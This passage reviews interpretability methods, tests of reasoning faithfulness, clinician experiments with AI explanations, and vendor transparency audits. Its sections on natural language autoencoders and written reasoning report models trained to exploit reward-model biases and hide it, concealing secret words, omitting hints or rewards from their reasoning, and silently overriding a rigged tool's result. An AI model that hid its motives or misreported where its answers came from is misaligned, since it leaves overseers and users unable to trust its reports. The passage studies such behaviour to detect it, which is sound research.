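Readable features are a by-product of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an SAE would score just as well in training if nobody could understand its features. Researchers usually check a feature's label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. That check can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that usually accompanies it.

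Ladner and Althoff cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who applied the randomization test to SAEs by training them on language models with random weights. The feature labels scored about as well as those for trained models, so a good label score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The labels may score well because text has its own structure, which partly survives a random network, as the edges did in Adebayo's images. Ladner and Althoff also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same model with the same data learn different features.

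### Removing the supposed cause

Intervening is a stricter test, because researchers read the result from the original model. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 example from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Researchers there asked Claude Haiku 3.5 a two-step question, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph included a "Texas" feature that became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the swap would probably have had some other effect. Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard, though the features belong to a transcoder, not the model itself, and each graph takes a lot of human effort.

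Many users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) choose features by how closely they track a behavior across many texts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether this measure predicts the effect of removing a feature. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with 34.9% probability. Removing the top-ranked feature for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%.

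Guo and colleagues chose that example after the fact, but it fits their overall results. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from a simple statistical fit got the direction of the change right in 17–35% of the removals that had any effect, while predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97%. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the statistical fit probably did worse partly because it sometimes predicted no change. A list of features that accompany an answer is therefore a poor guide to what produced it.

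### Rewording the input

Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are when the wording changes. They took Wikipedia sentences that each contained a word with many meanings, and compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after paraphrasing the text leading up to it. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from a lexical database, a medium one replaced all the content words, and for a major one, a language model rephrased the sentence.

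The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 features share 10, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over each model's layers.

| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
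| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.78 means that 17 or 18 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 means that 4 or 5 did. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasize come from the least stable layer of the least stable tool, the GPT-2 SAE.

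Ordinary rewording should reduce the overlap less than even the averages in the table suggest. Ladner and Althoff recorded the range of activations that the paraphrases produced, then searched that range for the point with the least overlap, which may not correspond to any actual sentence. They also picked words with many meanings because those are the hardest cases.

It's also unclear how much of the instability comes from the tools. A synonym can change a sentence's meaning, and in the GPT-2 experiments the model's predicted next token changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful list of features should change too. High overlap wouldn't prove faithfulness either, because a broken tool that always listed the same 20 features would score a perfect 1.

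For this reason, Ladner and Althoff also measured the tools' errors directly. They calculated upper limits on how far a tool's output could differ from the numbers it is supposed to reproduce, for any activation in the range. For GPT-2, the difference was substantial and grew in the later layers. When they retrained one SAE to handle the worst cases, the guaranteed upper limit fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a minor paraphrase, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to GPT-2's fragility. All five models are small, with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the models that vendors sell.

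### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that is responsible for a particular behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ by disabling everything else:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the performance of the whole model, $m(\emptyset)$ is its performance with every part fixed at its average value, and $m(C)$ is its performance with only the circuit still working. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model.

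Arora's team tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is". In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Circuits of ordinary neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features. At least for a task like this, researchers don't need an SAE and can avoid the errors it introduces.

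A circuit can pass this test and still explain little. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether other tasks depend on those parts just as much. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five open models. They used two methods for estimating which parts matter (the table gives results for both) and two sizes of part.

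| Parts of the circuit | Share of a typical example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 percentage points |

The circuits made of large parts are stable, but the model uses most of those parts for everything. The circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but the neurons change from example to example. SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested on one model, behaved much like neurons. If the same is true of drafting letters, a hospital could get a description that fits all the letters but explains little about any of them, or one that fits only a single letter.

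Li and Subramani do not regard shared parts as necessarily a defect, because reuse may be what lets a model generalize. The disagreement they found between methods is harder to excuse. For large parts, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 that one of the methods gave for circuits of two different tasks. The disagreement problem described by Krishna and colleagues thus also affects methods that examine the inside of a model.

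### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

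$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. When the summaries were used, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so there is little sign of a private code.

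The researchers also tested whether editing an NLA's text could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, and usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in this text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and in roughly half of the attempts it ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

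NLAs have also helped researchers investigate a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The planted behavior in Anthropic's "auditing game" was harder to find. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. To win, the auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model's odd habits all came from its information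 about reward-model biases.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed.

The result also depended on how the test was set up. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents. An outside auditor without the model's weights could not build one. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let auditors search only the first-stage training documents, the search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

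In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a secret word that each test model had learned to conceal. They applied a natural language autoencoder to the difference between the activations of each altered model and its original, and recovered the word for most of the models. An auditor needs access to both versions to use this method.

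### False details and what reconstruction can verify

NLAs regularly invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente's team found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that statements recurring across several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. A reader can catch an invented chronicle by looking at the passage, but cannot check a statement about the model's internal reasoning this way, and that reasoning is usually what the reader wants to know about.

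Reconstruction is only a weak check on whether individual claims are true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took a publicly released NLA for the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 and replaced 1,517 specific claims in its texts with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction became measurably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time. But the score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente's team found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

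Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text describes what the activation does. A license plate likewise identifies a car without describing it. Experiments such as the one with the mouse are better evidence because they show that the activation affects the output, but they do not show whether it represents a plan, an instruction or only a tendency toward certain words.

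There are partial remedies. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn the activation back into something like the source text, which a person can inspect, and then have a separate model answer questions about it. Depending on the type of text, this recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Anthropic reads NLA texts for their themes and confirms findings by other means before fully trusting them.

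The computation required also limits the use of NLAs. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation. A 300-word discharge letter has roughly 400 tokens, so explaining every token would take about 150,000 words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens.

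### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the only explanation most doctors and lawyers will ever see. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain option. If a model switches to the suggested option, the hint very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

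Similar omissions occur in a newer model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after giving it background instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula. When the formula was included, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward in its output. The researchers call this behavior brittle because it depended on the size of the reward and did not appear when they used Anthropic's public service.

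A case from Anthropic's tests before the release of Opus 4.6 is closer to professional work. The model had to use a software tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. An NLA and an attribution graph both indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that figure. The answer was correct, but a user would have assumed that it came from the tool. If the tool were a dose calculator or an interest-rate table, the same omission would hide a discrepancy that someone ought to investigate.

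A model's written reasoning can also contradict its answer. On one problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 but kept answering 48. The researchers had suspected that it had memorized such problems with wrong answers from its training data.

These individual cases show that written reasoning could still be unfaithful in the models of 2025, but not how often, because researchers examined them only when something looked wrong. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs have the same weakness as written reasoning, because training produces text that accompanies a process and people then read that text as a report on the process.

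### What a deployer can use

SAEs, transcoders, circuits and NLAs all require access to a model's activations, and many of the tests also require the weights. A hospital that receives only text from a vendor's model cannot use any of these methods. It has to rely on the developer's reports, but it can ask whether anyone confirmed a finding by intervening in the model or only inferred it from a list of features or an NLA's text.

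A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers has more options. Anthropic has released code for training NLAs and trained NLAs for several open models, and labeled SAE features are public for many others. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA can still be used after the model receives light additional training, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. A hospital that has adapted an open model to its own letters might therefore not need to train a new NLA. It would still need staff who can interpret the results. Dingeto tested one of these public NLAs and could tie few of its specific claims to the reconstruction.

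Changing the input requires no access to the model's internals. A law firm can delete the clause that a contract summary cites and see whether the summary changes. A hospital can run its own version of the hint experiment by adding a colleague's mistaken opinion to a set of test records, then counting how often the model's recommendation shifts toward that opinion and how often its written reasoning mentions it. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, the hospital should run each record several times with the opinion and several times without it. A few hundred records would give it a rate for its own patients and tool, which no laboratory study can supply. The rate applies only to the version tested, so the hospital has to repeat the test after every update the vendor discloses.

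## Experiments on professionals who are shown explanations

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if it doesn't improve the decisions of the doctor who reads it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give professionals the same kinds of cases with no AI, with an AI answer alone, and with an AI answer plus an explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. Many studies compare only the first and last, and so wrongly attribute the answer's effect to the explanation.

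### Four outcomes

Professionals may like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, decide correctly more often, or get better at rejecting the model's errors. Researchers measure liking and trust with questionnaires, and the other two effects by checking decisions against known answers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with advice. The two can differ because someone may distrust a system but still have to use it. Reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

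More correct decisions don't imply more rejected errors. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and the model is right 80% of the time. A doctor who accepts every answer improves to 80% but catches none of the model's errors. Researchers can detect this by asking for a diagnosis before and after they show the advice, and then calculating two rates:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by correct advice}}$$

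$$\text{Relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all correct first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

A doctor who accepts all of a model's advice scores 100% on accepting correct advice and 0% on rejecting wrong advice. A study that records only final answers can't be used to calculate either rate, because a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the model may have copied it or made the mistake independently.

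### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to write a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

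One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, with its errors left in. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
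|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | | |
| Unexplained answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first item, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

In the last column, the lower figure is for cases where the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, the explanation was wrong whenever the diagnosis was.

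Radiologists were also more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the unexplained answer, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and than with the ranked list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). But GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. One more correct answer adds 5 points to the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice, so better answers could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

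Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favored step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They correctly object that this second check discards the cases where AI support mattered most, but in those cases the accuracy of the advice changed along with the format, so their effects can't be separated. The trial is good evidence that radiologists do better with a model that reasons step by step and displays its reasoning, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improves their judgment. This difference should matter to regulators who require explanations as a safeguard, though it may not matter to a hospital that only wants more correct diagnoses.

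The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge the advice. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 28% of the time, across all such cases, with an unexplained answer. The step-by-step group followed correct advice more often, 91% to 94% of the time, against 81% to 90% for the unexplained answer. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step format, so the 30.4% depends heavily on which four they were.

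The result for the ranked list is more surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering anything else. This doesn't explain why radiologists so often chose the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list, even though the correct one was further down in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

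GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help, so a radiologist who copied all its answers on these cases would have scored higher than the average colleague who tried to judge each answer.

### What explanations add to an AI answer

Other experiments keep the model's answers the same and add an explanation. In a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the map, 31% were for the worse.

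Saliency maps are a weak form of explanation because they show which areas of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that names features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and marks them on the image. The system diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two of these features, so the features it names determine its diagnosis.

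One study tested 116 clinicians on diagnosing melanoma with and without an AI system. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly) was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The explanations did not improve accuracy significantly, but they raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. When the system was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. This increase could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points), but there is no sign that explanations helped the clinicians reject errors.

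A later study by much of the same team found that explanations improved accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each and tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant and amounts to about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

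Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. The model was more accurate this time, the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust after every image, and the system displayed only its highest-confidence explanation. In the 2024 study it had listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. If this last change explains the difference, a shorter explanation may help more than a complete one.

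But the dermatologists diagnosed each image first with the AI answer and later with the explanation. No comparison group saw the images twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second viewing. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors have limited ability to recognize medical images they have seen before, but the studies they cite are from radiology. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, the increase from 84.0% to 86.3% was not statistically significant, possibly because the group was smaller.

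### When the model is wrong

The best-known trial of over-reliance on AI used deliberately biased models. In 2022 and early 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to assess whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

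Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explained predictions from an ordinary model raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explaining the biased model's predictions did not mitigate the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how these explanations visibly pointed to irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction, but too few did.

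Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, chosen so that the model was wrong on about a third. The geneticists gave an answer, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. Thirteen also saw saliency maps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth mattered.

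| Model's prediction | Net change in correct answers per 100, prediction only | Net change in correct answers per 100, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |

Wrong predictions therefore did about the same harm with or without explanations. But when the prediction was wrong, the geneticists' confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale among those who saw explanations and by only 0.06 among those who didn't. The explanations seem to have made the geneticists slightly more doubtful without leading them to a better diagnosis, though the groups were too small to draw much from this difference.

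In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. The 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who took part saw a heatmap first, then the model's answer. For examinations that contained a fracture or other abnormality, their accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the answer. When the model was wrong, the heatmap and answer together lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

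These results have serious limitations. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% of participants used a phone. The heatmap also appeared before the model had given an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding a heatmap to an answer. Both groups did, appropriately, trust this poor model less at the end than at the start.

An explanation can also do harm when the advice is unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers showed eight clinicians a model's recommended insulin doses. For ten cases, the researchers secretly scrambled the explanations so that they contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit clinicians had gained from genuine explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, particularly for junior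 doctors. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the measure combined dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a larger experiment on mammography, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to accept incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so poor explanation software cannot account for this result. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

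### A review of 51 imaging studies

In a search up to November 2025, Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The table gives the results of those that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated the explanation as useful | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
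| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are worse for outcomes closer to what a patient would care about, and only six studies tested safety directly. In one of them, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong.

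Most of the studies are also weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and only eight of the 51 had a low risk of bias. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. This rule is crude, but it is hard to generalize about a profession from so few people.

Even the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate what explanations contribute. The review's examples of improvement include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the AI's prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points. The review also describes the geneticists as highly satisfied with their saliency maps, whereas Sümer and colleagues themselves report that participants were skeptical of the explanations.

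The reviewers prefer explanations based on examples, partly because of a well-designed experiment with 118 participants. People who saw counterfactuals, in this case altered images, reported more trust and satisfaction than people who saw saliency maps, but the participants were not medical experts. The review's 51 studies also do not cover the whole field, since they include neither of the melanoma studies.

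### Which explanations helped, and whom

Saliency maps have the poorest record. They often make clinicians feel they understand a model, but the better experiments rarely find that the maps improve diagnosis. Adding more detail doesn't always help either. In a breast-cancer experiment that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the researchers added tumor locations and confidence levels to the AI's output.

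Explanations that use a profession's own concepts look more promising, as in the 2025 melanoma study. In one study of prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated saliency maps and similar methods poorly. In another, seven radiologists responded well to an interactive system that explained its predictions in clinical terms. The two groups used different systems, so these results are only weak evidence that the type of explanation caused the different responses.

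Another approach gives people material to compare for themselves. In one experiment, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the AI's reliability. These are the two positive safety results in the table, and both studies were small.

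Raees and Papangelis find a similar pattern among experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most of them with laypeople. Interfaces that made people think harder before accepting advice, or that offered a second opinion, tended to help. Explanations based on examples or on important inputs had no clear effect. This conflicts with the imaging review's positive assessment of examples, possibly because people had to use the examples differently. A doctor who must compare a patient with three earlier ones has to think about the case, but a user can ignore an example shown beside a finished answer.

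Studies disagree on whether experience affects how much professionals benefit from AI with explanations. In He and colleagues' insulin study, clinicians' doses differed from those chosen by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Compared with no AI, the full system significantly reduced junior doctors' errors but barely changed those of senior doctors. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations helped the most experienced clinicians slightly more, and in the 2025 study experience made no difference.

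One explanation is that inexperienced people respond more strongly to any feedback. Junior doctors gained more from good explanations of insulin doses and lost more from scrambled ones, and student radiographers changed their minds more often than qualified ones. A hospital that introduces an AI tool to support its least experienced staff should therefore test how they respond when the tool is wrong. But there were only four junior doctors, so the explanation remains a guess.

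### From written cases to practice

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and several features of that design could change the results, most importantly how often the model is wrong. Researchers include many errors so that they have enough to study, but the balance of benefit and harm depends on how many they include. For the geneticists who saw only predictions, the model was right about two-thirds of the time and the net gain was 5.6 correct answers per 100. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had responded to each prediction in the same way, the gain would have been 17 per 100.

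Professionals would probably respond differently to explanations after using a model for a long time. A radiologist who has seen 50 correct answers in a row may stop reading the explanations and miss the next error. A session with 16 or 20 cases is too short to detect this. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a model or grew tired of its explanations. Almost none of the 51 studies they reviewed included patient outcomes, and only four evaluated explanations during real or nearly real patient care.

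The cases are also unusual. Half of the images in the 2025 melanoma study were melanomas, and every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to take a biopsy. In a clinic, most moles are plainly harmless, so an explanation has fewer chances to improve a decision and more chances to cause a false alarm. A dermatologist in a clinic can also ask how long the mole has been there, which could make the explanation less useful. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, but a radiologist with a long list of scans may not read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, which averaged 189 words. On the other hand, clinicians may be more careful when a mistake would harm a real patient.

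These results are even harder to apply to lenders, lawyers, auditors and judges. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed involved business or workplace tasks, but 20 of the 22 relied on laypeople or crowd workers, who lack a loan officer's training and responsibility for bad loans. These professions also differ from medicine in how people learn about errors. A biopsy can prove a dermatologist wrong within days, but a bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its loan officers get little feedback that could teach them when to overrule the model.

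## Audits of what AI vendors publish

When a professional can't tell from an explanation that a model is wrong, other facts may still help, such as whose records the vendor trained it on and how often it failed in tests. Usually only the vendor has these facts. Researchers carry out disclosure audits to find out how many of them vendors publish.

### How a disclosure audit works

The auditors first list indicators, which are specific pieces of information that a vendor could publish. They then search public documents or ask each vendor for a report, and score what they get. Some audits give one point or none for each indicator, while others allow half a point for a partial answer. The more careful audits also let vendors see the draft scores and correct them.

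The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), has 100 indicators worth one point each. They cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The developers then had a week to respond, and the scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. An audit that gives vendors no chance to respond can therefore make them look more secretive than they are.

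Searching is also unreliable. For six developers that did not write their own reports, the team searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed, and for 8 it missed information they had found.

### The 2025 scores

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write reports. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted took part, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

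| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Developer | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Developer | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Developer | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team | Both |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Developer | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Developer | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Developer | Both |
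| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team | Both |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Developer | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team | Both |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a mean score of just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. However, the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable.

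Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, and two of them improved a lot.

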